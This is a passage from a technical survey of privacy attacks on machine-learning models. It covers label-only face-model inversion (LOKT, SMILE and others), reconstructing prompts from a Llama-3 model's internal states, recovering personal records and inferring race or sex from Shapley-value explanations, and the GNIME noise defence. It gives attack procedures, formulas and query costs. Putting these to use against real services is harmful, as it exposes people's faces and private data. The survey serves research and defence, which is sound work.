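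LOKT labels synthetic pictures instead. Its generator takes a random code and the number of the person to draw, and its discriminator has an extra output, a classifier $C$ over the target's classes. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The generator draws a picture $x_g = G(z, y)$ of person $y$, and the attacker sends it to the target, which returns the label $f(x_g)$.
2. The discriminator learns to separate synthetic pictures from public photographs $x_p$, and the classifier learns the target's label.
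3. The generator learns to produce pictures that pass as real and that the classifier assigns to person $y$.

If $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real, the two losses are

$$L_{D,C} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_p)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(x_g))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_C(f(x_g) \mid x_g)\big],$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(x_g))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_C(y \mid x_g)\big].$$

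Suppose the generator produces an image meant to show person 7, but the target labels it as person 12. The classifier learns to label the image as person 12, matching the target. The generator then updates its weights to move the classifier's output for the image towards 7. This update has to go through the classifier because the target's label alone provides no gradient. The public photographs only show what real faces look like, and the target never labels them.

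At first the target's label almost never matches the requested one. The match rate then rises over 100,000 rounds, so the generator gradually produces examples of people whom the public photographs hardly cover. With the same surrogate architecture and white-box attack as in the first two tests, attack accuracy reached 42.1%. Some of this gain may come from having more data rather than better-balanced data, since LOKT labelled 12 million synthetic pictures, while CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs.

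LOKT can use the classifier as the surrogate, but it works better if the attacker generates and labels another 500,000 pictures and trains one or more ordinary classifiers on them. The best version used three of these classifiers together.

### Why labels are enough

A surrogate can match a target's labels but not its gradients. This matters less for class inversion, because the gradients only have to lead to a picture that the target would also assign to the victim with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on 500,000 generated pictures that the surrogate had not been trained on. Most pictures with a surrogate probability above 0.9 also had a high probability under the target, and few had a low one.

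This is surprising, since the attacker never sees the target's probabilities. Their explanation relies on an earlier finding that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they learn the exceptions. Among the images that the target labels as one person, some show nearly the same face and others have little in common. The target tends to assign high probabilities to the images that share a face. These are also easier to learn, so the surrogate becomes confident about them first.

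Nguyen and colleagues show this training pattern for only twelve people, and an optimiser may find exceptions that are rare among generated pictures. Running the same white-box attack on the target itself is a more direct test, although a real attacker could not do this. PLG-MI reached 99.0% on the target and 93.9% on the three surrogates, while KED-MI, an older attack, reached 81.1% and 69.0%. Using the surrogates' gradients instead of the target's therefore lowered the result by about 5 percentage points for PLG-MI and 12 for KED-MI.

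### Comparison with boundary probing

The earlier label-only attack uses no surrogate. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, reasoned that the most representative picture of a person lies far from the boundary where the target's label changes. Their attack, BREP-MI, starts from a code whose picture already gets the victim's label. It tries 32 random directions $u_n$ at a distance $R$ from that code, and moves away from those that lead to another label:

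$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n:\, f(G(z + R u_n)) \neq y} u_n ,$$

where $N = 32$ and $\alpha$ sets the step size. When all 32 pictures get the victim's label, the attack multiplies $R$ by 1.3 and continues. Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier the average direction approaches the true gradient as $R$ grows. On a deep network, accuracy rose from 23% at the starting radius of 2 to 80% among the people for whom the attack reached a radius of 12.55, then fell at larger radii.

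The table compares the two attacks, as Nguyen and colleagues measured them, on one network architecture, FaceNet64. FFHQ is a varied collection of portraits.

| People the target recognises | Attacker's photographs | BREP-MI | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 from CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% |
| 200 from FaceScrub | Other people in FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% |
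| 200 from FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.3% | 53.7% |
| 50 from PubFig83 | Other people in PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| 50 from PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.8% | 94.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues give the margin as more than 15%, meaning percentage points. It ranged from 16 to 24 points in these six tests and reached 30 against another architecture, VGG16. LOKT still scored 93.2% in the first test when it used essentially the same generator architecture as BREP-MI, so a better generator does not explain the difference. People who compared the reconstructions with real photographs preferred LOKT's 64% of the time, a smaller advantage than the classifier's scores might suggest.

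The choice of photographs used to train the generator matters about as much as the choice of attack. Switching to FFHQ lowered both attacks' scores by about 30 points on CelebA but raised both on PubFig83, where the other generator was trained on photographs of only 33 people.

### When a surrogate saves queries

LOKT needed 12.7 million queries against the CelebA target, about 30% fewer than the 18 million BREP-MI needed. But LOKT makes its queries once, for a surrogate that covers every class, whereas BREP-MI's boundary probing needs new queries for each victim. If Nguyen and colleagues attacked the same 300 people as Kahla and colleagues did, BREP-MI used about 60,000 queries per person. At that rate, LOKT needs fewer queries only if the attacker targets more than about 210 people, and for a single victim it needs about 200 times as many.

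Boundary probing may need even fewer than 60,000 queries. Kahla and colleagues found that 10,000 to 16,000 queries recover a representative image. The attack then continues until 1,000 attempts at a larger radius have failed, which uses another 32,000 queries (32 per attempt) without improving the result. An attacker who stopped earlier could match LOKT's query count even for most of the 1,000 people, though with less accurate reconstructions.

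A target that returns probabilities gives a search more information. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents RLB-MI, which trains an agent by trial and error to propose codes. The agent's reward rises with the target's confidence in the victim and with the victim's lead over the next most likely person. RLB-MI runs 40,000 trials per victim. On a CelebA recogniser with the FaceNet64 architecture, it reached 79.3%, compared with 72.1% for BREP-MI and 74.1% for KED-MI, which had the target's real gradients.

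LOKT scores higher, at 93.9% on the same type of recogniser, although it uses only the target's predicted labels. The two results come from separate experiments, but the BREP-MI figures in those experiments differ by less than two percentage points, so the comparison is probably fair. Much of the advantage may come from LOKT's generator, which is trained to produce images of the target's classes, whereas RLB-MI and BREP-MI search a generator trained without the target.

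Several later attacks also search without a surrogate:

- *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses several agents to find a distribution of suitable codes instead of a single code, with results comparable to the best black-box attacks of the time.
- *PPO-MI* (2025) trains an agent with a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to adjust a code step by step.
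- *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) handles services that return only a score for how similar a submitted face is to a stored one. It builds the face from standard patterns called eigenfaces and uses the scores to refine it.

### Targets with thousands of classes

Most of these tests use small photographs and at most 1,000 people. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked publicly available face recognisers trained on 2,622, 8,631 or 10,575 people. It fed 20,000 generated faces to one of those trained on 8,631 people, and 66% of those people were never the top answer. Doubling the number of faces hardly helped, because most of the new ones were labelled as people who already had many. BREP-MI and LOKT have no generated faces to start from for a person whose label never appears.

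Li and colleagues' attack, SMILE, requires probabilities, which contain some information about people who never come first. It has three stages:

1. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target and trains a surrogate on the answers. The surrogate starts as a face recogniser trained on other people, and only its last layers change, because retraining the whole network on so few examples ruins it.
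2. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, which produces a starting code for each victim.
3. A search without gradients improves that code, using about 1,000 queries to the target per victim.

The surrogate's training has to cope with a few very common classes and thousands of rare ones. SMILE trains three classifiers on top of the shared layers and penalises them for being too similar, so that they complement one another. It also gives more weight to faces whose most likely class is rare, and counts a class as present whenever it is among the ten most likely. The weight is

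$$w_c = \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,n_c + 1}},$$

where $n_c$ is how often class $c$ appears in those lists. A class with one appearance gets a weight of 0.53, and a very common one close to 0.1.

In one test, these changes raised the surrogate's accuracy on private photographs from 5% to 22%. That is still far below the target's 94%, so the surrogate can't replace the target as LOKT's surrogate does, but it only needs to start the last search in roughly the right place.

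SMILE's main advance is that it needs fewer queries. The figures for RLB-MI and SMILE come from Li and colleagues, and those for BREP-MI are based on the estimate of 60,000 queries per person.

| Attack | What the target returns | Surrogate | Queries for 1 person | Queries for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOKT | Label | Yes | 12.7 million | 12.7 million |
| BREP-MI | Label | No | About 60,000 | About 3 million |
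| RLB-MI | Probabilities | No | 80,000 | 4 million |
| SMILE | Probabilities | Yes | 3,500 | 52,500 |

Commercial face recognition services charge at least about a tenth of a cent per query. At that price, attacking 50 people costs about $50 with SMILE, $4,000 with RLB-MI and $12,700 with LOKT. The query count for RLB-MI is higher than necessary because it includes two queries per trial. At the published setting, both are for the same picture, so one would be enough.

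The gain in accuracy is less consistent. Li and colleagues attacked 49 people per target, so each person changes a score by about two percentage points. With a generator trained on CelebA, SMILE scored 39% to 44% against one recogniser of 8,631 people, depending on the surrogate's architecture, and RLB-MI scored 43%. Against a recogniser of 10,575 people, SMILE scored 39% to 52% and RLB-MI recovered nobody. RLB-MI's scores on the smallest target are probably too high, because the judging classifier accepted some badly distorted pictures. A white-box attack recovered all 49 people from the 8,631-person recogniser, where SMILE reached at most 44%, so access to the target's real gradients remains a large advantage.

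An attacker who doesn't care whom they expose can reconstruct some people's faces from labels alone. When the attacker submits generated faces, the target model labels them as some people much more often than others. Li and colleagues chose victims from the people who came up often, trained a surrogate on 2,500 labels and attacked it without querying the target again. Between 16% and 39% of the reconstructions matched the right person, depending on the target, the surrogate and the generator.

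### Copying a language model to recover prompts

Surrogate gradients can also help recover text. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a user's prompt from a language model's internal states, the lists of numbers a layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). This is an instance inversion because the attacker wants one particular prompt.

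The attacker sees the model's outputs and its internal states for the victim's prompt, but not its weights. They also know which layer the states come from and can obtain the states for their own texts. An ordinary chatbot customer would not have this access, but an outside auditor who checks a model's internal states for signs of false or unsafe answers might. So might a company that runs the later layers of a model whose first layers run on the user's device.

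The attack relies on the fact that many deployed models are modified versions of public ones. The attacker first identifies the public model from the internal states, which a set of small detection networks did almost perfectly. They then train a copy $\hat f$ of the public model so that its states at layer $l$ match the target's on their own texts:

$$\min_{\hat f} \sum_i \big\lVert h_l^{\hat f}(x_i) - h_l^{f}(x_i) \big\rVert_2 .$$

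To recover a prompt, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find input vectors that reproduce the observed states, then replaces each vector with the token whose vector is closest.

Dong and colleagues tested two models derived from Llama-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used states from the middle layer and about 9,500 general texts to train the copy. The table gives the F1 score for recovered tokens, from 0 to 100. "Without copying" means the attacker used the public Llama-3 unchanged.

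| Target | Type of prompt | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical texts | Mental health | 32 | 43 |
| Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical texts | Programming | 19 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1 | Mental health | 28 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1 | Programming | 16 | 17 |

Copying helped against the fine-tuned model but made little difference against Llama-3.1, which had more extensive further training. In the paper's best-known result, an attacker who had the target's actual weights recovered nearly all of a 4,112-token medical prompt, with an F1 of 87.

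Recovering a prompt from a language model requires a more exact surrogate than recovering a face from a face recogniser. In class inversion, many pictures of the victim count as a success, so a small error in the gradient may still lead to an acceptable picture. Only one prompt is correct, and in the final step each token is either right or wrong. Even with the target's true weights, the attack once returned "boyfriend" for "friend" because the two tokens have similar vectors. Any mismatch between the surrogate and the target makes such mistakes more common.

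The better of the attacks that did not need access to the weights used no surrogate. Dong and colleagues trained an inversion model to translate internal states directly into text, much as Yang, Chang and Liang had trained one to turn predictions into faces. They trained it on states from Llama-3.1, and it scored 79 on mental health prompts even when they applied it to states from Llama-3. It scored 41 on programming prompts, which were unlike its training texts.

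## Recovering tabular records from Shapley values

A bank's loan model takes a table row as input, with perhaps 10 to 25 features such as age, income and repayment history. An explanation usually gives one score per feature, so it has as many numbers as the row itself, whereas a 16-by-16 saliency map has far fewer numbers than the photograph it explains. If the model is simple enough, an attacker can recover the row from these scores by arithmetic, without training an inversion model.

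### What a Shapley value measures

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. When it is used to explain a model's prediction, the features are the players, and the amount to be divided is the difference between the prediction for one person and the prediction for a baseline record, such as the average customer. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to that difference.

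To compute it, the service starts from the reference record and switches the features to the person's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the prediction. The change can depend on which features have already been switched, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

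$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $x_S$ is a record with the person's values for the features in $S$ and the reference values for the rest. The Shapley values add up to the prediction for the person minus the prediction for the reference.

### Solving for the features of a linear model

In a linear model with weights $w_i$, switching feature $i$ from its reference value $r_i$ to the person's value $x_i$ changes the prediction by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, whatever the other features are. Every order gives the same contribution, so that is also the average. If the service averages over many reference records, their mean $\mu_i$ takes the place of $r_i$:

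$$s_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = \mu_i + \frac{s_i}{w_i}.$$

Some versions of the method estimate the missing features from the known ones instead of inserting reference values. The formula then requires independent features, because correlated features would otherwise share the attribution.

Suppose a model computes $3a - 2b + 5$, where $a$ has a mean of 4 and $b$ has a mean of 10, and a stolen report lists a person's Shapley values as 6 for $a$ and −8 for $b$. The attacker solves $3(a-4) = 6$ to get $a = 6$, and $-2(b-10) = -8$ to get $b = 14$. The model's prediction for these recovered values is −5, which matches its prediction for the average person (−3) plus the two Shapley values.

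An attacker who can get explanations for their own queries doesn't need to know the weights or the means. Suppose they submit two records, and the Shapley value for $a$ is −12 when $a = 0$ and 18 when $a = 10$. They can then use the line through those two points to convert anyone else's Shapley value for $a$ into $a$ itself. The same two queries can calibrate every other feature that differs between them and has a nonzero weight.

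In *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics* (2024), Toma and Kikuchi proved that a linear regression from Shapley values to features has zero error when the target model is also linear. Their proof requires more auxiliary records than features, because their attacker fits each feature to all the Shapley values without knowing that only one of them matters. In a toy test with four features, the regression recovered every value exactly. A decision tree trained on the same Shapley values had an average error of 1.00, about as large as the typical spread of the features.

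Logistic regression, a standard model for credit decisions, is linear in the log-odds of default but not in the probability, so the exact formula applies only if the service computes Shapley values for the log-odds.

### How errors in a surrogate carry over

A bank might send explanations to its customers but return only rounded predictions to outsiders. The attacker could fit a linear surrogate to those predictions and use its weights to decode a stolen report. If the surrogate's weights are 2.9 and −2.1 instead of 3 and −2, and the attacker knows the means, the estimates are

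$$a = 4 + \frac{6}{2.9} \approx 6.07, \qquad b = 10 + \frac{-8}{-2.1} \approx 13.81 .$$

Writing $\hat w_i$ for the surrogate's weight and $\hat x_i$ for the estimate, the error is

$$\hat x_i - x_i = (x_i - \mu_i)\left(\frac{w_i}{\hat w_i} - 1\right).$$

A wrong weight in the surrogate makes the person's estimated distance from the mean too large or too small, here by about 3% too large for $a$ and 5% too small for $b$. The attacker therefore recovers an average person's values correctly whatever the surrogate's weights are, but the error grows with distance from the mean. For someone with $a = 24$, the attacker would estimate 24.69. If the attacker also has the wrong mean, every estimate shifts by the same amount.

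### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A weight near zero makes the division unstable. Suppose the service rounds Shapley values to two decimal places, which introduces an error of up to 0.005. With a weight of 3, the recovered feature is off by less than 0.002, but with a weight of 0.01 it can be off by 0.5. A surrogate may also get the sign of a small weight wrong, which puts the recovered value on the wrong side of the mean. If the weight is exactly zero, the Shapley value is zero for everyone and contains no information about the feature.

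Interactions between features mix their Shapley values. For the model $f = ab$, with reference values of 4 and 10, the two values are

$$s_a = \tfrac12 (a-4)(b+10), \qquad s_b = \tfrac12 (b-10)(a+4).$$

The person with $a = 6$ and $b = 14$ gets 24 and 20. The attacker now has to solve both equations together instead of solving for each feature separately. There are two solutions, the true one and $a = -5.6$, $b = -15$. If $a$ and $b$ are an age and an income, the attacker can discard the negative pair, but a model with many interacting features may leave several plausible candidates.

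Estimating Shapley values by sampling can add random error to the recovered record. The exact formula needs the model's output for $2^n$ combinations of $n$ features, over 16 million for a record with 24, so services usually average over a random sample of feature orders. This adds no error for a linear model with a fixed reference, because a feature's contribution is the same in every order. For other models, it adds error to the Shapley value and so to the feature recovered from it. The attacker's inverse map amplifies this error when the feature has little influence on the output. Sampling the reference records causes errors even for a linear model, because the attacker then has a slightly wrong mean.

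Toma and Kikuchi blame sampling for the small errors that remained when they attacked linear models with few auxiliary records, but the attack itself may be a more likely cause. They followed an earlier method that trains a neural network to do the inversion. The network has to learn a linear relationship from examples, whereas a linear regression assumes one.

### Learning the inverse map from queries

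*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) introduced that earlier method. The attacker queries a service to learn how its Shapley values relate to the features, then uses that relationship to infer another person's features from the Shapley values in their report. This is an attack only if the report omits the features. The paper notes that a Google demonstration showed only the Shapley values, while IBM's printed the private features next to them.

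They tested the explanation tools of Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM, using models they had trained on six public datasets. The datasets covered incomes, bank marketing, credit cards, hospital readmissions, truck failures and insurance. The models were neural networks, support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. All features ranged from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of a feature's range, or about seven years for ages from 17 to 90.

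An attacker with auxiliary data submits records from the same population as the victim and trains a small neural network to recover features from Shapley values. With 100 queries, the average error was about 0.10. In the paper's example of a neural network trained on the credit card data, sixteen times as many queries reduced the error by only 0.03.

A revision of the paper withdrew a theorem that had motivated this attack, because its proof contained an error. The revision instead relies on the empirical observation that no two records in the experiments had the same Shapley values, so the network had a consistent mapping to learn. The results did not change.

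On the income data, the attack's error against a neural network was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for a guess drawn at random from the auxiliary records. The attack also beats always guessing each feature's median, which is a stronger baseline. A random draw has at most twice the median's error, so the median's error here must be at least 0.097. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who had only the prediction, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the Shapley values reveal beyond the prediction itself.

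Without auxiliary data, the attacker submits random records and recovers one feature at a time. To estimate a victim's age, they collect at least 30 random records whose Shapley values for age are close to the victim's, and average the ages in those records. If the ages span more than 0.4 of the range, the attack returns no estimate. The attack assumes that a feature's Shapley value depends mostly on that feature, and in a linear model it depends only on that feature.

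Luo and colleagues define "success rate" as the share of features that receive an estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. Toma and Kikuchi define it as the share of features that an attack estimates to within a set margin of the true value, so the two papers' rates are not comparable. The table gives the share of features with an estimate on Google's service, with 100 queries and with 1,600.

| Data | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Boosted trees |
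|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 59% → 80% | 56% → 96% | 45% → 59% | 47% → 75% |
| Hospital readmissions | 39% → 83% | 38% → 70% | 28% → 45% | 32% → 54% |
| Truck failures | 78% → 99.7% | 90% → 96% | 31% → 49% | 29% → 38% |
| Insurance | 95% → 97% | 61% → 75% | 32% → 45% | 30% → 34% |

With 100 queries, the average error on the estimated features was about 0.14. An attacker with no knowledge of the population therefore recovers fewer features, and less accurately, but can do so with only 100 queries.

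Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable of the four, probably because their outputs are often nearly linear in their important features. The two tree-based models change their predictions in steps, so a range of feature values can have the same Shapley value.

The attack's results also differed between services. For the neural network on the credit card data, it gave estimates for 64% of features on IBM's tool, 69% on Microsoft's and 80% on Google's. Google sampled up to 50 random orders, while the other two used SHAP, a package that estimates Shapley values by regression. The comparison may not be even, because Luo and colleagues state that it used 1,000 queries per service, but several of the Google figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for 1,600.

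### Which features leak

Luo and colleagues express the leak in a feature's Shapley value as mutual information, the number of bits it reveals about the feature. If the Shapley values and the sampling errors both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, this is

$$I = \frac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}.$$

If the Shapley values vary four times as widely as their sampling errors, they leak 2 bits, enough to place the person in one of four equally common ranges. They leak nothing only when they consist entirely of sampling error, which would make them useless as an explanation.

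In practice, sampling error gave almost no protection. Luo and colleagues tested boosted trees on the credit card data and reduced the error from a fifth of the Shapley values' range to zero. The share of features the attack could estimate rose only from 47% to 48%.

A feature's influence on the model mattered much more. On the credit card data, the attack with auxiliary data had an error of 0.064 for the feature most correlated with the model's output and 0.281 for one with hardly any correlation. In the dataset's usual column order, these are the customer's latest repayment status and sex. The attack therefore uses the explanation to recover most accurately the features that a customer most needs explained.

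Other explanation types were harder to invert with this method. On the income data, the error was 0.153 for DeepLIFT and 0.188 for LIME, the latter barely better than the random draw. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. LIME fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around one record and reports the simple model's weights. For a linear target, those weights are much the same for every record, as a plain gradient would be.

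Toma and Kikuchi ran the attack against five types of model on three datasets. With LIME explanations, the attack beat random guessing every time, so LIME is not safe, although Shapley values leaked more on average. The researchers also found that the attacker's training algorithm affects the error, so one failed attack is weak evidence that an explanation protects the record.

### Inferring race or sex

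An attacker may want only one sensitive feature. If a linear model gives sex, coded 0 or 1, a weight of 0.5, and 70% of people are coded 1, the Shapley value for sex is 0.15 for people coded 1 and −0.35 for people coded 0. An attacker who knows the sign of the weight can therefore tell a person's sex from the sign of the Shapley value.

A developer might therefore withhold race and sex from the model. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could still infer them from explanations of the remaining features. They trained neural networks on data about incomes, reoffending, credit cards and law students. The attacker then trained a classifier to make the inference, using auxiliary records with known race and sex. They tested four explanation methods, including GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

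Duddu and Boutet report F1 scores instead of accuracy, and take the scores for predictions alone from an earlier study with the same set-up. The scores below are averages over their datasets and explanation methods.

| Inferred feature | From the explanation | From the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Race, used by the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sex, used by the model | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Race, withheld | 0.83 | 0.83 |
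| Sex, withheld | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations leak more than predictions in both settings, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this in their survey. The scores support this conclusion only where the model uses race or sex, because the explanation gives no clear advantage when the developer withholds them. Giving the attacker the prediction as well as the explanation lowered the averages to 0.80 for race and 0.74 for sex. An ideal attacker would ignore an unhelpful input, so the drop points to a weakness in the attacker's trained classifier, and a better one might infer more from the explanations.

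Unequal group sizes also explain much of the high scores. About 81% of the people in the reoffending data are men, so labelling everybody a man gives an F1 score of about 0.89. With sex withheld, the attack scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on this data. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing attribute inference with the result of guessing the most common group, and with what can already be inferred from other features.

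The remaining features can act as proxies for the missing one. The public income data, for example, has a column for family relationship with the values "husband" and "wife". Duddu and Boutet argue that proxies don't account for their results, because race and sex were almost uncorrelated with the other features. But they report an average over the features, in which positive and negative correlations can cancel, and a classifier can also combine several weakly correlated features.

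Whether inference through a proxy reveals anything new depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has only a stolen explanation can use it to infer a person's other features, and from those their race or sex. In Duddu and Boutet's scenario with withheld features, however, the attacker can choose the records to submit, and so already knows the other features. The explanation then adds nothing, because the service computed it from those features and a model that never received the person's race or sex. The attacker could do at least as well by training a classifier directly on the records.

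## Defences that alter the explanation before release

A service can change each explanation before sending it out, so that users can still read it but attackers learn less from it. For images, the best-tested defence of this kind is the Generative Noise Injector for Model Explanations (GNIME). Jeong and colleagues, who developed it, describe it as the first defence against inversion attacks that exploit explanations. GNIME leaves the target model and its predictions unchanged, so a service can add it to a model already in use.

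### Training a noise generator against an attacker

GNIME trains two networks against each other. A noise generator $N$ takes an explanation map $e$ and a prediction $o$, and returns an altered map $\hat e = N(e, o)$. An inversion network $h$ plays the attacker and tries to reconstruct the photograph $x$. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the generator fixed and train the inversion network to reconstruct photographs from both the original and the altered maps, by minimising
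$$L_h = \lVert h(e,o) - x \rVert^2 + \lVert h(\hat e,o) - x \rVert^2 .$$
2. Keep the inversion network fixed and train the generator to change the map as little as possible while making the reconstruction as bad as possible, by minimising
$$L_N = \lVert \hat e - e \rVert^2 - \lambda\, \lVert h(\hat e,o) - x \rVert^2 .$$

Both losses average the squared differences over pixels. The first includes the original maps so that the inversion network doesn't specialise in altered ones. After 500 epochs, the service discards the inversion network and passes every map through the generator before releasing it.

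The weight $\lambda$ balances distortion of the map against protection. Jeong and colleagues set it to 500 for faces and 100 for the other datasets. At 500, increasing the map's distortion by 0.001 lowers the generator's loss if it raises the reconstruction error by more than 0.000002. Even so, the average distortion stayed below 0.005 on faces, probably because the inversion network can learn to ignore a useless map and rely on the prediction. Further distortion then no longer raises the reconstruction error, and the first term of the generator's loss keeps the map close to the original.

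A service that wants less noise can rescale it after training. If $n = \hat e - e$ is the noise and $\sigma^2(n)$ its variance across pixels, the service releases

$$e' = e + n\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2(n)}} .$$

Jeong and colleagues call $\gamma$ a bound, but the formula sets the noise variance to exactly $\gamma$, so it also amplifies weaker noise. Applying the formula only when the variance exceeds $\gamma$ would make $\gamma$ an upper bound.

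### Why the attacker has to keep learning

GNIME was compared with two simpler defences whose noise had the same average size. One adds Gaussian noise, and the other optimises the noise separately for each map to increase the error of a single, already trained inversion network.

Adding random noise to an explanation map can still leave private attributes easy to infer. Suppose one cell of the map is 0.4 for people with light eyebrows and 0.6 for people with dark ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker who guesses "dark" whenever the cell is above 0.5 and "light" otherwise is right 84% of the time. If nine cells show the same difference and have independent noise, an attacker who averages them is right 99.9% of the time.

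Noise optimised against that fixed rule would move 0.4 to 0.51 and 0.6 to 0.49, so the rule would fail every time. But an attacker who trains on the altered maps would learn that 0.51 now means light eyebrows, and would be right every time. The best change moves both values to 0.5, which removes the difference and alters each cell by 0.1, the typical size of the random noise. Training a generator against an opponent that keeps retraining pushes it towards this solution, because the opponent soon learns to use any difference that remains.

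### Results with the defence in place

Jeong and colleagues trained a separate attack network for each defence, on the maps altered by that defence, as a real attacker would have to. The table gives attack accuracy on CelebA, where the prediction-only attack reaches 2.2%.

| Map | No defence | Random noise | Optimised noise | GNIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
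| Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| LRP | 21.5% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 3.3% |

An LRP map raises attack accuracy by 19.3 percentage points over the prediction alone. GNIME removes 94% of that gain, compared with 49% for optimised noise and 30% for random noise. GNIME works almost as well on gradients, but with Grad-CAM it removes only 74% of the gain, and the attack still identifies twice as many people as it would without a map.

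The defence also hides details of the particular photograph. The average F1 score of the classifiers for hats, earrings and open mouths fell from 0.77 to 0.30, close to the score when the attack uses only predictions.

On CIFAR-10, GNIME lowered the accuracy of the attack with LRP from 66.5% to 32.9%, compared with 29.7% for predictions alone. Random and optimised noise both left it near 58%. GNIME was less effective on handwritten digits. Reconstructions from defended LRP maps had an SSIM of 0.74, down from 0.98, but predictions alone gave 0.55. GNIME removed only 57% of the similarity that the map had added, so some of the person's handwriting still leaks.

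GNIME was trained on the target's half of the data according to one passage of the paper, and on the attacker's training photographs according to another. The second arrangement would favour the defence, because the generator would have been trained on the same photographs that the attacker uses for training.

### Whether the altered maps are still useful

A service could reach the prediction-only level simply by releasing no maps, so GNIME is better only if people can still learn something from the altered maps.

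To test this, Jeong and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its original map and, separately, by its altered map, which darkens the pixels rated as unimportant in each map. They then compared the two resulting pictures using the features in the target's second-to-last layer. A similarity score of 1 would mean the target represents both pictures the same way.

| Dataset | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LRP |
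|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

They conclude that the explanations largely keep their function. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. Both pictures contain the same photograph, so two quite different maps might still produce similar features. The test also has no baseline, such as a blank map or the map of another photograph, to show what a useless map would score.

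The paper gives a rough idea of that baseline elsewhere, where it compares original photographs with reconstructions from predictions alone, using the same kind of score and a classifier of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 these reconstructions score 0.83, although their SSIM is only 0.17, so a score of 0.88 for a defended LRP map is unimpressive. On CelebA they score only 0.19, so the defended maps' scores of 0.67 to 0.81 mean more. But LRP, the map that most needs the defence, has the lowest of those scores, 0.67.

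Reducing the noise makes the maps more faithful but less safe. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.0040 to 0.0005 raises the usefulness score from 0.63 to 0.85, and Jeong and colleagues found that protection falls roughly in proportion.

Even small, nearly invisible noise can make an explanation misleading. A driver who disputes a classification needs to know whether the mouth or the eyes mattered more, and a small change can reverse that order if the two scores are close. A more direct test than measuring the noise would be to cover the regions that the altered map ranks highest and check whether the target model's confidence drops as much as when the original map's highest-ranked regions are covered. Another would be to ask people to use both maps for a real task, such as finding out why the model made a mistake.

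### Accuracy below the prediction-only level

GNIME seems to do even better against a more realistic attacker, one with less suitable photographs. Jeong and colleagues reached this conclusion after training the attack on FaceScrub instead of CelebA. The defence then lowered attack accuracy with LRP from 20.9% to 0.12%.

Guessing at random among 1,000 people gives 0.1%, so the attack using the defended map was close to chance. The same attacker would identify 1.7% of people by ignoring the map and using only the prediction. The effective drop is therefore from 20.9% to 1.7%, a reduction of 92% rather than the reported 99.4%. A defence that changes only the map can't reduce a sensible attacker's accuracy below that of the best attack that doesn't use the map.

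The map may mislead this attacker because the generator changes CelebA maps differently from FaceScrub maps, so what the attack network learned on one collection fails on the other. Average pixel error was lower with the defended map (0.027) than with predictions alone (0.032), even though the reconstructions lost the person's identity. An attacker who judged the two methods by pixel error could easily choose the wrong one. A service would be unwise to count on that mistake, since an attacker can produce both reconstructions and search for matches to each.

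### Attackers who adapt

Retraining the attack on defended maps is the most basic adaptation, and GNIME withstood it. But the attacker kept the same type of network and the same squared-error loss that GNIME had trained against. Zhou and colleagues showed that prediction-only attacks can identify far more people from the same information when they use a loss aimed at recognition. Nobody seems to have tried such a loss on maps altered by GNIME. Those maps might still contain small details that matter for identity but hardly affect pixel error.

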